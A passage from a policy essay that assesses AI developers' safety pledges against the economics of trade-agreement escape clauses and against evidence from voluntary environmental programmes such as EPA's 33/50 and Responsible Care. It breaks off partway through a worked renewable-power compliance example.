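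Investors who sue over a company's statements usually have more success when the statements are specific. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against the insurer Cigna over statements about integrity and compliance, which it considered too generic for investors to rely on. Shareholders of the coal company Massey Energy sued after an explosion killed 29 miners in 2010. They cited the company's published injury rates as well as its general claims about safety, and in 2012 a judge allowed the case to proceed. It later settled for $265 million, without a final ruling on whether Massey had misled anyone.

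### Does liability teach companies to promise less?

A general counsel who compared those two cases might advise an AI company to delete every number from its framework. SB 53 creates a similar incentive, because a promise to filter 99 percent of dangerous questions is much easier to breach than a promise to take appropriate measures. The nonprofits' suit could also discourage companies from being frank about risks, because much of its evidence came from the companies that gave the clearest warnings.

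The timing of past revisions does not show that liability was the main cause. xAI changed several promises from "will" to "may" in August 2025, before SB 53 became law. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause soon after the law took effect, but it had other reasons, which it explained at length. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which has legal force, is stricter in two respects than its voluntary Preparedness Framework. It has no competitor clause, and it sets a lower threshold for severe harm.

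A company could keep its ambitious promises in a voluntary policy and put only modest ones in the framework it designates under SB 53. The law would still prohibit misleading statements about the voluntary policy, but it might not require the company to follow that policy.

SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation probably gives large companies little reason either to keep their promises or to weaken them. Larger penalties would strengthen both incentives, unless the law also set a minimum standard that companies could not edit out of their frameworks. Article 55 of the AI Act sets such a standard in general terms. A company that deletes a safeguard from its framework can no longer be held to that promise, but it must still satisfy the Commission that it has dealt with the risk.

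## When an exception strengthens an agreement, in theory and in trade

A company worried about liability can delete a promise, or keep it and add an exception. Economists who study trade agreements think exceptions are often a good idea. They argue that an exception can keep a rule from collapsing in the first serious emergency, provided that a party has to give something up to use it. This argument gives limited support to the exceptions in AI pledges, because companies usually give up little by using them and decide for themselves when they apply.

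### What the exception should cost

Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, imagine two countries that have agreed to keep trade barriers low. Each government faces pressure from its own industries to raise them. Usually it can resist, but now and then a price shock or a new technology makes the pressure overwhelming. If the government can only comply or cheat, it cheats, its partner retaliates, and cooperation may end for good. Rosendorff and Milner add a third option, which is to raise barriers temporarily, accept a visible penalty, and then return to the agreement. The partner tolerates this because it may want to do the same one day.

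The same reasoning applies to a company. Suppose a firm has promised to test its models before release, and skipping the tests gains it 2 in a normal month and 6 in an emergency, such as when its funding depends on a launch. If using the exception imposes a loss of 4, the firm complies in normal months, because it would lose more than it gained. In an emergency it uses the exception and comes out 2 ahead. Any loss between 2 and 6 has this effect. If there were no loss, the firm would use the exception every month, and the promise would not constrain it.

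The firm would never pay a price of 7, but it could still break its promise. Suppose that a breach would end an arrangement whose future benefits are worth 5 to the firm. In an emergency, the firm would gain 6 by breaching and lose 5, for a net gain of 1. Using an exception at a price of 4 would leave it with 2, so it would pay and stay in the arrangement. At a price of 5.5, the exception would leave it with only 0.5, so it would breach. If nobody can force the firm to pay, the price therefore has to be between 2 and 5. Rosendorff and Milner derive an upper limit of this kind and show that two identical countries would agree on a price no higher than the limit.

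They illustrate the trade-off with exchange rates. Under the Bretton Woods system after the Second World War, a country could devalue its currency if it was in "fundamental disequilibrium", a term even economists could not agree on. Countries used this exception often, which limited cooperation. The later European Exchange Rate Mechanism grew stricter about devaluations, and Britain and Italy left it in 1992. Both systems had many other problems, so these examples illustrate the theory more than they test it.

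*Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (Lohmann, 1992) analyses a variant from central banking. A government that wants people to believe its promise of low inflation can appoint a central banker who is tougher on inflation than it is. But this banker will respond badly to shocks to the economy. In Lohmann's model the government therefore keeps the right to dismiss the banker, but incurs a penalty if it does. If the penalty is 4, the banker can ignore a disagreement worth 2 to the government but has to give way when it is worth 6. An AI company could copy this by letting its leadership overrule a safety committee only after a board vote and a public explanation.

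### Who says there is an emergency

A price also removes the need to verify the emergency. If a firm pays 4 to skip its tests, outsiders know that skipping them was worth at least 4 to it. They only have to check that it paid, which is the international institution's job in Rosendorff and Milner's model.

If a firm can use the exception without giving anything up, but only in emergencies, somebody has to check that the emergency is real. The exception works if outsiders can do this reliably. If they can't, and the firm declares emergencies itself, it will declare one every month, because it gains 2 by doing so in a normal month. Audits can help if the penalty is large enough. If auditors catch one false declaration in four, the penalty must be more than 8 for the expected penalty to exceed the 2 that the firm gains by lying. AI companies mostly decide for themselves when their competitor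 clauses apply, although OpenAI would have to announce that it was using its own.

Another solution is to drop the exception and set a looser limit. Kuenzel (2019) describes a model by Beshkar and Bond in which countries do this when it is hard to verify one another's circumstances. They agree on tariff ceilings well above the tariffs they charge, so they have less need for exceptions. When verification is easy enough, they set tight ceilings and rely on exceptions for flexibility. In the virology example, a threshold of 70 that the company can never waive might be better than a threshold of 60 that it can waive simply by claiming an emergency. But the company may then release a model that scores 69 even when there is no emergency.

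Accepting a penalty to use an exception shows that a firm badly wanted it, but not that the emergency was beyond the firm's control. Buzard's *Endogenous Politics and the Design of Trade Institutions* shows that a traditional escape clause stops providing useful flexibility when lobbies exploit it to seek protection. This can explain why trade rules tie some exceptions to measurable economic indicators instead of political pressure. At an AI company, a sales team could promise a large customer a new model before testing is finished. The leadership would then face a real emergency that its own staff had created.

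An exception is also hard to limit to people with good motives. *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions* (2022) criticises lawyers for allowing exceptions only when a government has a single permissible objective. Trade policies come out of bargaining, and an industry that wants protection will often ally with environmental or public health groups. Likewise, an AI company that says it must release a model to keep up with a careless rival may sincerely believe this and also want the revenue.

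### Why a company would sign at all

Rosendorff and Milner argue that exceptions make agreements easier to reach, because negotiators worry less about a bad bargain if they can get temporary relief from it. Karnofsky defended competitor clauses on similar grounds. But a company also needs a reason to want the agreement, and a common one is fear of legislation.

In *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, Segerson and Miceli (1997) model polluters who join a voluntary agreement because of the threat of legislation. They returned to the subject in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements: Good or Bad News for Environmental Protection?* (1998).

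Suppose a firm sees a 30 percent chance of a law that would cost it 100 a year. The expected cost is 30 a year, so a firm that cares only about the average will accept a voluntary duty costing up to 30 a year to avoid that risk. A firm that dislikes risk will accept somewhat more. The public may also benefit, since it gets a sure improvement instead of a 30 percent chance of one, and the firm may find cheaper methods than a legislature would have required.

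This assumes that signing removes the threat of a law. If signing only cuts the chance of a law from 30 to 10 percent, it is worth 20 to the firm, and if the law is equally likely either way, signing is worth nothing. The firm will also accept no stricter duty than it has to. If legislators lose interest after it accepts a duty costing 5, it has avoided an expected cost of 30. So whether the agreement is good news depends a lot on how much the government demands.

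The threat of a law can also fade. If a new government reduces the chance of a law to 10 percent, the firm will accept a duty costing at most 10. If it has already accepted one costing 25 a year, it now loses 15 a year by complying and will look for the cheapest way out. It will probably keep equipment it has already paid for and cut recurring expenses such as testing. An AI company might therefore keep a filter after cutting the team that checks whether it works.

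Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers programmes in which a government offers companies modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. He argues that these may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. In that case, a voluntary pledge is a sign that companies have little to fear from legislation.

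A threat against a whole industry also lets some firms benefit from the others' efforts. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, study an industry that faces an emissions tax unless it meets a joint target, and find that some firms still have a reason to join the agreement when others benefit without joining. Suppose three of five firms can meet the target between them. Each of the three will accept a cost of up to 30 because it knows the threat will return if it leaves, while the other two pay nothing. This is unfair but may be enough for pollution, because three firms can cut emissions on behalf of five. It is not enough for AI models that help people make weapons, since either of the other two firms could release the model that does the damage.

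### What trade safeguards cost

Governments have used exceptions in trade for decades. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), and later under the World Trade Organization (WTO), a country may restrict imports temporarily if a surge in them seriously injures a domestic industry. Trade lawyers call these restrictions "safeguards", which has nothing to do with safeguards on AI models. The WTO's *Agreement on Safeguards*, in force since 1995, sets several conditions:

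- **Evidence.** The country must investigate, hear from importers and exporters, and publish its reasons. If it claims that injury is only threatened, it needs facts, "not merely" an "allegation, conjecture or remote possibility".
- **Time limits.** A restriction can last four years, or eight with an extension. If it lasts more than a year, the country must loosen it gradually. Normally the country cannot restrict the same product again until an equal period has passed, with a minimum of two years, though it can repeat restrictions of 180 days or less sooner.
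- **Compensation.** The country must try to offer the affected exporters something of equivalent value. If they reach no agreement within 30 days, the exporting countries may withdraw equivalent concessions of their own. They must wait three years to do so if imports rose in absolute terms and the country followed the rules.
- **Notice.** The country must immediately notify a committee of WTO members when it opens an investigation, finds injury or decides to act.

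In urgent cases the country can raise tariffs for up to 200 days before it finishes the investigation. If it then finds no serious injury, it has to refund the extra tariffs it collected.

The limit on repeated use also gives countries a reason to save the exception, because a country that restricts steel imports today may be unable to do so in a worse year. This helps when governments know more than outsiders do about the pressure they face, a situation that *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) analyses. An AI company that could waive a test only once every two years would similarly have to consider whether to use its waiver on this launch.

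In practice, governments have mostly used less demanding exceptions. Rosendorff and Milner count only 150 uses of the GATT safeguard clause from 1950 to 1994, compared with over two thousand antidumping cases since 1970. Antidumping duties are extra tariffs on goods that foreign companies allegedly sell at unfairly low prices, and a country that imposes them owes no compensation. Governments also pressed exporters to limit their own sales "voluntarily".

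The 1995 agreement banned these voluntary limits and made safeguards more attractive by delaying retaliation. But Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, found that safeguards remained relatively unpopular. According to the WTO's *World Trade Report 2009*, countries opened an average of 205 antidumping investigations a year and only 12 safeguard investigations. These counts somewhat overstate the gap, because a safeguard applies to imports from every country, while each combination of country and product counts as a separate antidumping case. The University of Turku's *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements* adds that WTO dispute rulings have overturned many safeguards, which is another drawback of using them.

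So making one way out easier may achieve little if an even easier one is available. This could explain why AI companies have often revised their frameworks but no developer is known to have formally invoked a competitor clause. Rosendorff and Milner thought renegotiating a whole trade agreement would be by far the most burdensome way to get flexibility, but rewriting a framework may be the least burdensome way for an AI company that doesn't need anyone else's consent.

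### Do countries with an exception promise more?

Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested the theory on the GATT and WTO, using antidumping as the main exception. A country needs a domestic antidumping mechanism to use this exception, so they could compare countries with and without one. A country that already plans to open its markets may set up the mechanism for that reason, which would make a simple comparison misleading. Their statistical model corrects for this and for the fact that countries choose whether to join.

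After the correction, countries with an antidumping mechanism were significantly more likely to join the WTO, to accept tighter limits on their tariffs, and to charge lower tariffs in practice. The last result is the most impressive because it concerns the tariffs countries charged, not just the commitments they signed. But Kucik (2010), in *The Political Economy of Designing International Trade Institutions*, acknowledges critics' reply that countries may only have moved protection from tariffs into less visible barriers. These barriers can be high. By the WTO's figures, American antidumping duties averaged about 41 percent between 1980 and 2005, compared with ordinary tariffs of about 5 percent in a partly overlapping period.

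Moore and Zanardi (2009), in *Does antidumping use contribute to trade liberalization in developing countries?*, studied 23 developing countries from 1988 to 2004 and found no support for the idea that antidumping actions were a safety valve that helped them keep cutting tariffs. This result is less favourable, but the two studies do not necessarily conflict, because one is mainly about having an exception and the other is about using it. Having an exception may encourage a country to promise more, but frequent use undoes some of the benefit.

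There is better evidence that countries use exceptions more in bad times. The WTO reports that antidumping investigations rose from 163 in 2007 to 208 in 2008 as the world economy went into recession. Research described on VoxEU found that governments were more likely to raise tariffs after an import surge in industries where imports were normally steady, which suggests they were responding to something unusual.

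None of this tests the most important claim for AI pledges, that exceptions must be burdensome to use. Antidumping is one of the less burdensome exceptions, although a country still has to investigate and show injury. Exceptions may also exist because somebody lobbied for them rather than because they suit everyone. Kucik's later study of 330 trade agreements found that the make-up of a country's economy strongly predicted how flexible its agreements were. He argues that industries competing with imports want exceptions, while exporters bear much of the cost.

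### Where the assumptions fail for catastrophic risks

In the trade model, the two sides negotiate what a side must give up to use the exception. Each wants to give up little itself but wants the other to give up more, so they settle on something in between. An AI company that writes its own framework has no one to negotiate with. The people a dangerous model might harm are not parties to the pledge, and unlike a trading partner, they will never want to use the exception themselves.

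The model also depends on repeated dealings. In the worked example, staying in the arrangement was worth 5 to the firm. Suppose this falls to 1, perhaps because the firm expects to get so far ahead of its rivals that it will no longer need their cooperation. Breaching now benefits the firm even in a normal month, because it gains 2 and loses only 1. An exception priced below 1 would keep the firm from breaching, but the firm would use it every month. No price the firm would pay voluntarily can then limit the exception to emergencies. Rosendorff and Milner show that an agreement with an exception can survive however little the parties value the future, but they count paying for the exception as cooperation, so an agreement can survive in this sense while hardly anyone follows the rule.

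Hidden breaches cause the same problem. Exporters soon notice a new tariff, but outsiders may never learn that a company skipped a test on an internal model. If they detect one breach in five, a loss of 5 becomes an expected loss of 1, and the firm again prefers to breach. If the firm must give something up to use the exception, it can then expect to lose more by using it openly than by breaching in secret.

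Rosendorff and Milner also assume that emergencies strike each country independently, although they say that relaxing this assumption would not change their central result. When one AI company releases a model, it creates an emergency for all its rivals at once. If they all use their exceptions in the same month, the public will lose most of its protection just when it needs it, even if each company incurs the right penalty.

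Irreversible harm is the most serious difficulty. A country can lift a trade barrier and refund a tariff, but a company cannot recall model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Suppose an untested release in an emergency has a 1 percent chance of causing harm worth 10,000. The expected harm is 100, but the firm pays only 4 for an exception that gains it 6. That price keeps the firm in the arrangement and limits the exception to emergencies, as the theory predicts, but the public would be much better off if the firm never used the exception.

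Raising the price to 100 would make the firm take the harm into account, but the firm would never pay that much. In an emergency it would breach instead, since it gains 6 and loses only 5. An exception cannot solve this problem at any price. Someone would have to be able to stop the release or make the firm lose more than 6 from a breach.

Arms control treaties may be a better model for the worst risks. Rosendorff and Milner note that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, most of the SALT agreements on strategic weapons, and the treaties on intermediate-range nuclear forces have no temporary escape clause, although some let a country withdraw after giving notice. Their explanation is that leaders face fewer surprises at home over weapons than over trade. Another reason may be that no country wants a rival to be temporarily exempt from a limit on nuclear missiles. Withdrawing after notice carries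 no penalty, but the notice period gives other countries time to react before they lose the treaty's protection.

### Predictions to test in other industries

If these models are right, pledges in other industries should show several patterns:

1. Companies will use free, self-declared exceptions in ordinary times, and will use exceptions with a substantial price mainly in bad ones. If free exceptions turn out to be rare even when they are profitable, reputation or conscience is doing more than the theory allows.
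2. When a pledge has several ways out, companies will choose the cheapest, including rewriting the pledge. Putting a price on one will mostly push them toward another. This should also hold where the price is an environmental payment in place of compliance.
3. Self-declared exceptions will spread to cases they were not meant for, unless an outsider approves each use or a measurable event triggers it.
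4. Voluntary programmes will achieve more while companies expect a costly law, and less as that threat fades. Programmes without a credible threat will mostly attract companies that need to change little.
5. When the threat is against the whole industry, some companies will stay out and let the others do the work.
6. Pledges will hold better among companies that need one another's cooperation for years and can see each other's breaches. If pledges hold equally well where breaches are hidden and members can leave without loss, the theory is missing something important.

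## What emissions data show about voluntary environmental programmes

American chemical companies that signed their industry's voluntary code went on to pollute at least as much as similar companies that did not sign. Companies that joined the government's 33/50 programme probably cut their emissions more than others did, although researchers disagree about how much of the difference the programme caused. Both cases are good tests of voluntary pledges because American factories above a certain size must report their toxic emissions every year, whether or not they have made a pledge.

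### Who chooses to join

Factories in a voluntary programme can cut their emissions more than other factories even if the programme has no effect. Suppose participants cut their emissions from 100 to 60 over five years, while non-participants cut theirs from 100 to 80. If the participants had already ordered cleaner equipment and joined to get credit for it, they would have made the extra 20-unit cut without the programme.

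Economists call this problem self-selection. It can also hide a programme's benefits. If the factories that join are the ones that find it hardest to cut pollution and want help, they may improve more slowly than factories that don't join, even though the programme is helping them.

Researchers can't assign factories to a programme at random, so they look for other ways to make the comparison fair. The simplest is to compare factories of similar size in the same line of business. Another is to compare each factory with its own earlier record, which removes the effect of any difference between factories that stays constant, such as an old building. Neither method helps much if a factory joins because its circumstances are about to change, as in the new equipment example.

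### The 33/50 programme

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 programme in 1991 to reduce releases of 17 toxic chemicals. It was named for its targets of cutting releases from 1988 levels by 33 percent by 1992 and by 50 percent by 1995 (Resources, *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation*). The targets applied to total releases, and each company decided how much to cut and how. The EPA called participation "enforcement neutral" (Innes and Sam 2008), meaning that companies would get no relief from normal enforcement for joining and no special scrutiny for refusing.

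Bi and Khanna (2008), in *Impact of EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program on Toxic Releases*, report that releases fell 55 percent between 1988 and 1995, beating the programme's final target. Only 17 percent of eligible firms joined, but they had produced 61 percent of the releases in 1988. More than a quarter of the fall came by 1991, before the programme could have done much. By counting from 1988, the EPA let companies take credit for cuts they had already made.

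Khanna and Damon (1999), in *EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program*, studied the chemical industry. They estimated each firm's likelihood of joining from its characteristics and used this to correct the comparison between participants and other firms. According to Bi and Khanna's summary, participation significantly reduced releases between 1989 and 1993. Firms joined partly for public recognition and partly to avoid potential liabilities and the costs of compulsory regulation, which fits the theory that companies volunteer when they fear legislation.

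Gamper-Rabindran (2006), in *Did the EPA's voluntary industrial toxics program reduce emissions?*, left out two of the 17 chemicals in the 33/50 programme. Both damage the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol required companies to phase them out by 1996 regardless of the programme. For the other 15 chemicals, she found significant reductions in some industries and some kinds of release but not in others. She also raised the possibility that companies had cut releases by recycling more, whereas the EPA had wanted them to produce less waste.

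The two chemicals made up about 14 percent of the 1988 total, according to Bi and Khanna. Their emissions fell by 86 percent during the programme, compared with 40 percent for the rest, so they account for roughly a quarter of the overall cut. Including them makes the programme look more successful, but the treaty does not explain the large remaining cut.

Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna raised a more damaging objection in 2007. (Neha Khanna is a different economist from Madhu Khanna, who worked with Damon and with Bi.) They found that the programme's effect disappeared once they allowed for the cuts firms had made before it started and for the general downward trend in emissions. But Innes and Sam also allowed for the trend, and still found that participants cut their emissions by more, during the programme and in the three years after it ended.

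Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers counted participants. Most treated every facility of a participating company as a participant. In Bi and Khanna's data, the 1,268 participating companies had 5,832 facilities, of which only 1,033 took part. Suppose all the facilities are the same size, and those 1,033 each cut emissions by an extra 20 percent while the others make no extra cuts. The companies' average extra cut is then only about 3.5 percent, which a study could easily miss.

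Bi and Khanna estimated from facility-level data that participants' annual rate of reduction was 35 percent higher than that of non-participants. If non-participants cut their releases by 10 percent a year, for example, participants would cut theirs by 13.5 percent. The published version of the study, *Reassessment of the impact of the EPA's voluntary 33/50 program* (2012), also found that participants cut releases significantly faster, and that the effect looks weaker in company-level data. Using facility-level data brings back some of the selection problem, since a company may enrol the factories it already plans to clean up. Bi and Khanna tried to correct for this statistically, but they may not have removed all of it.

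The facilities that joined in 1991 made the largest cuts, while later joiners did not do significantly better than non-participants. The EPA first invited 600 top firms, including the largest polluters, which had the most to cut and probably the most to fear from bad publicity. Firms that joined later could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing much, as the theory predicts when some companies can rely on the efforts of others.

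### Responsible Care without outside checks

American chemical companies wrote the rules of Responsible Care themselves, whereas the EPA chose the chemicals and targets in 33/50. The companies' trade association adopted the Responsible Care code in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Every member had to sign the code.

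The code contained more than 100 management practices but no emission limits. It required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, nobody else had to verify it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI companies that set their own thresholds and judge their own compliance are in much the same position.

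King and Lenox followed about 1,500 firms with 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions of each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's total with the level they would expect from its size and branch of the industry. Firms with higher emissions by this measure were more likely to be members of the programme, as were large firms and firms with well-known names.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. But after the code began, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing public attention to companies that had not signed.

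The researchers were cautious about concluding that the code did any harm. Members also improved more slowly relative to their own branch of the industry, but this gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed for permanent differences between firms. That test had little relevant data, because few firms joined or left after 1990.

In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger returned to the question with data up to 2001. Members' toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 percent a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6 percent for non-members. The difference may not be due to the code, because members started out dirtier and so probably had more easy cuts available.

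To make a fairer comparison, the researchers looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, local political pressure might force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Signing the code would then cost Dow less, and if it signed, its Louisiana plant would become a member too, although nothing there had changed. If the code works, the Louisiana plant should improve more than similar plants whose owners had no such reason to sign. Economists call the pressure in New Jersey an instrumental variable.

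If Dow uses what it learns in New Jersey to clean up in Louisiana as well, this method would make the code look better than it is. This error can't explain a disappointing result.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no sign, in either version of their study, that membership meaningfully reduced pollution on average. In a working paper covering 2,735 plants, they estimated that the effect of membership on pollution per employee lay between a 2 percent reduction and a 12 percent increase. In the version published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, they estimated that membership increased toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent. Because the estimate changed so much between versions, it is weak evidence that the code made pollution worse.

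A code could make pollution worse if signing it relieves the pressure on a company. King and Lenox describe a "smoke screen" in which good and bad companies look alike because all of them have signed, and a company can point to its membership after an accident as evidence that it took care. The smoke screen works only if outsiders can't easily see how each company performs.

The code does seem to have reduced accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69 percent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was 0.66, less than a quarter as large.

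The larger figure also looks a little odd, because the same study estimates a fall of 5.75 in the narrower class of accidents that the code most directly addressed. A part can fall by more than the whole only if the other accidents increased, so at least one of these estimates is probably quite inaccurate. Still, the code plausibly worked better for accidents than for pollution. An explosion can destroy the company's own plant and attracts public attention, while most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A company that learns how to prevent explosions therefore has a reason to do so even if nobody is checking.

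### Adding compulsory audits

The association announced in 2002 that outside auditors would have to certify its members. The system started in 2005, and members had until the end of 2007 to complete their first audits. According to a federal report that King cites in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox had helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. Later studies do not support the claim that the programme achieved its promise.

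Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members with non-members before and after certification became compulsory, using 1996 to 2010 data from 821 plants. On average, certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents either.

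Members and non-members were cutting emissions at about the same percentage rate, although a simple comparison in pounds seemed to favour the audits. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, found that the gap between the two groups' emissions narrowed by about 58,000 pounds per facility after certification began. But if a member emits 300,000 pounds and a non-member 100,000, and each cuts its emissions by 20 percent, the gap narrows by 40,000 pounds even though the member has cut no larger a share than the non-member.

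The audits may have failed because auditors certified that a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but did not require any particular level of emissions. A company with unambitious goals could therefore pass. Auditors under the 2026 White House Accord likewise check a company's controls against its own intentions.

Two other explanations are possible. By 2002 American law covered 75 percent of the activities in the original code, up from 13 percent in 1988, so the code may have had little left to add. The benefits may also have taken time to appear, since some of the draft study's estimates for 2009 and 2010 were more favourable. We can't tell from either study what would have happened if the association had required audits from the start, when there was more to gain.

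The programme still exists, and the association, now called the American Chemistry Council, publishes figures that are hard to interpret. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) says members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017. The 2024 edition showed a 2 percent increase since 2017 and noted that 14 percent more facilities were reporting. Nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits, but without figures for comparable non-members, nobody can tell whether the programme has made a difference.

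### A more favourable record for ISO 14001

ISO 14001 is an international standard for environmental management systems, and companies that adopt it can have outside auditors certify each facility. According to Vidovic and colleagues' draft, the two most systematic studies, by Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash in 2005 and by Michael Toffel in 2006, both found that certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones. Responsible Care had poorer results, although it modelled its certification on this standard. Potoski and Prakash called programmes like ISO 14001 "covenants with weak swords", meaning that audits give them some force even though auditors' findings stay private.

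King and two colleagues found in 2005 that certification gave outsiders evidence that a company was working on its management system, but was not associated with lower emissions. Some early studies reported large benefits, but they relied on questionnaires in which the managers who had chosen certification probably also judged whether it had worked.

Self-selection could explain why ISO 14001 looks better than Responsible Care. Factories choose whether to get an ISO certificate, and may do so because their managers already care about pollution or because a customer demands it. Members of the chemical association had to accept audits or leave, so the audits also reached reluctant companies. Potoski, Prakash and Toffel tried to correct for differences between adopters and non-adopters, but a manager's enthusiasm is hard to measure. If enthusiasm explains the difference, audits help companies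 that want to improve but do little for the others, which are the companies outsiders worry about.

### Inspectors and the threat of sanctions

*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) studied American facilities that had promised to police their own compliance with environmental law. Facilities were more likely to keep this promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were also more likely to keep it if they had made it without an explicit threat of sanctions.

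The second finding complicates the theory that threats make companies volunteer. When a regulator threatens a particular factory, the factory may make a promise only to relieve the pressure. A general expectation of inspections avoids this problem because it continues after the promise. Short and Toffel also found that facilities with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through. This is a problem for a programme like Responsible Care, which attracted the dirtier firms. They concluded that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

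Evidence from Ohio supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (2016) examined the state's Tox-Minus Initiative, which asked companies to reduce toxic emissions. Participants cut emissions covered by the Clean Air Act significantly more than non-participants did, and the degree of regulatory attention appeared to matter.

Comparisons of this kind can miss the effect of a threat to regulate a whole industry. If every factory expects a law, those outside the programme will also cut their emissions. A study will then find little difference between them and the participants, and the programme will look useless even if the threat has worked. Conversely, a government may credit a programme with cuts that companies made because they feared a law.

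Close supervision by a regulator has the most consistent support in these studies of any feature that might make a pledge work, but the evidence is only suggestive because regulators do not choose at random whom to inspect. The evidence on audits is mixed. The case for sanctions is weaker than it looks, because it rests largely on the failure of a code that had none. King and Lenox think that explicit sanctions administered by "informed outsiders" may be necessary, and they may well be right, but they acknowledge that they studied a single case. The association also never expelled anyone, so there were no punished companies to compare with the rest.

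### What a yearly emissions register made possible

All the American studies of pollution depend on the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register that the EPA has kept since 1987. A factory with at least ten full-time employees must report if it makes or processes more than 25,000 pounds of a listed chemical in a year, or uses more than 10,000 pounds in other ways. Factories in the register account for more than 95 percent of the chemical industry's production.

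The register gave researchers information that a programme's own reports would not have provided. It covered factories that had never joined, as well as members' emissions before they joined. Companies reported each chemical separately, so researchers could exclude the two ozone-depleting chemicals from the 33/50 results. Researchers also found that only a minority of participating companies' facilities had taken part.

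Compulsory reporting matters because voluntary reports can be misleading. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) cite research finding that companies chose strategically what to disclose to a voluntary American register of greenhouse gas reductions, and that the reductions they reported may have been mere greenwash. Vidovic and Khanna expected the same bias for other pollutants, so they used the compulsory register.

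Publishing the data also put direct pressure on companies. Resources reports that firms featured prominently in an advertisement naming major polluters immediately approached the EPA and promised to do better. This pressure may have reduced emissions before any voluntary programme existed, which is another reason to be careful about crediting the programmes with reductions.

The register relies on companies to report their own emissions. It also does not record how much they produce, so a factory that loses half its customers can look as if it has become cleaner. Companies do report how their output has changed since the previous year, but Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found these answers unreliable. A plant whose output fell by 20 percent might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. Both studies of pollution under Responsible Care used the number of employees as a rough substitute for output, but King and Lenox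 had employee counts only for 1996 and relied partly on these reported changes to estimate the counts for earlier years.

King and Lenox warned that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries, and frontier AI is one of them. Developers do not report the same quantities every year, and the regular summaries of internal risks that California now collects are confidential. Even with a good register, researchers would also need companies that have not signed for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger chose Responsible Care partly because many chemical firms had stayed out, whereas in industries with only a few large companies, nearly all of them tend to join at about the same time. The leading AI developers adopted their frameworks within a few years of one another, so researchers have few comparable companies that made no promise.

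## Environmental agreements in which exceptions had a price or needed approval

Some environmental rules have lasted for decades even though they let people miss a target or keep using a banned chemical. Those who did had to pay a set price or get someone else's permission. Neither condition guaranteed good results. Where paying was slightly cheaper than complying, nearly everyone paid, and some of the early permissions were generous. The European carmakers' agreement of 1998 had neither a price nor an approver, and the industry missed its target.

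Most of these rules are compulsory, and all of them deal with things that are easier to count than the dangers of an AI model. They are also among the better-known rules that have lasted, so they are more useful as examples of how to write an exception than as evidence of how often exceptions work.

| Rule | Exception | Who allows it | What it costs | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts renewable electricity standard | Pay for missing certificates | Nobody; paying is enough | $40 per megawatt-hour | Under 5% of the main requirement in 2023 |
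| UK Climate Change Agreements | Buy out a missed target | Nobody; paying is enough | £25 per tonne for 2024 | 1,502 payments for 2024 |
| Montreal Protocol's ban on methyl bromide | Critical uses | The treaty's members, on expert advice | No fee; a yearly case and a search for substitutes | Heavy at first, later a few tonnes |
| US orders to repair aircraft | A different repair or deadline | The aviation regulator | No set price; evidence of safety | Unclear |
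| European carmakers' agreement | None with a price | Nobody | A risk of regulation | Target missed in 2008 |

### Paying for missing renewable power

According to *U.S. State Electricity Resource Standards* (Barbose, 2026), 27 American states and Washington, DC require electricity suppliers to get a minimum share of their power from renewable sources. Suppliers prove this with certificates, each representing one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity. Many states also let suppliers comply by making an alternative compliance payment for each missing certificate.

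Massachusetts requires 30 percent in 2026 and charges $40 per missing megawatt-hour, under the Massachusetts Department of Energy Resources' *Renewable Energy Portfolio Standard* (2022). Suppose a supplier sells 1,000,000 megawatt-hours and has 270,000 certificates. Leaving aside a special rule for solar power, which has a higher payment, the calculation is:

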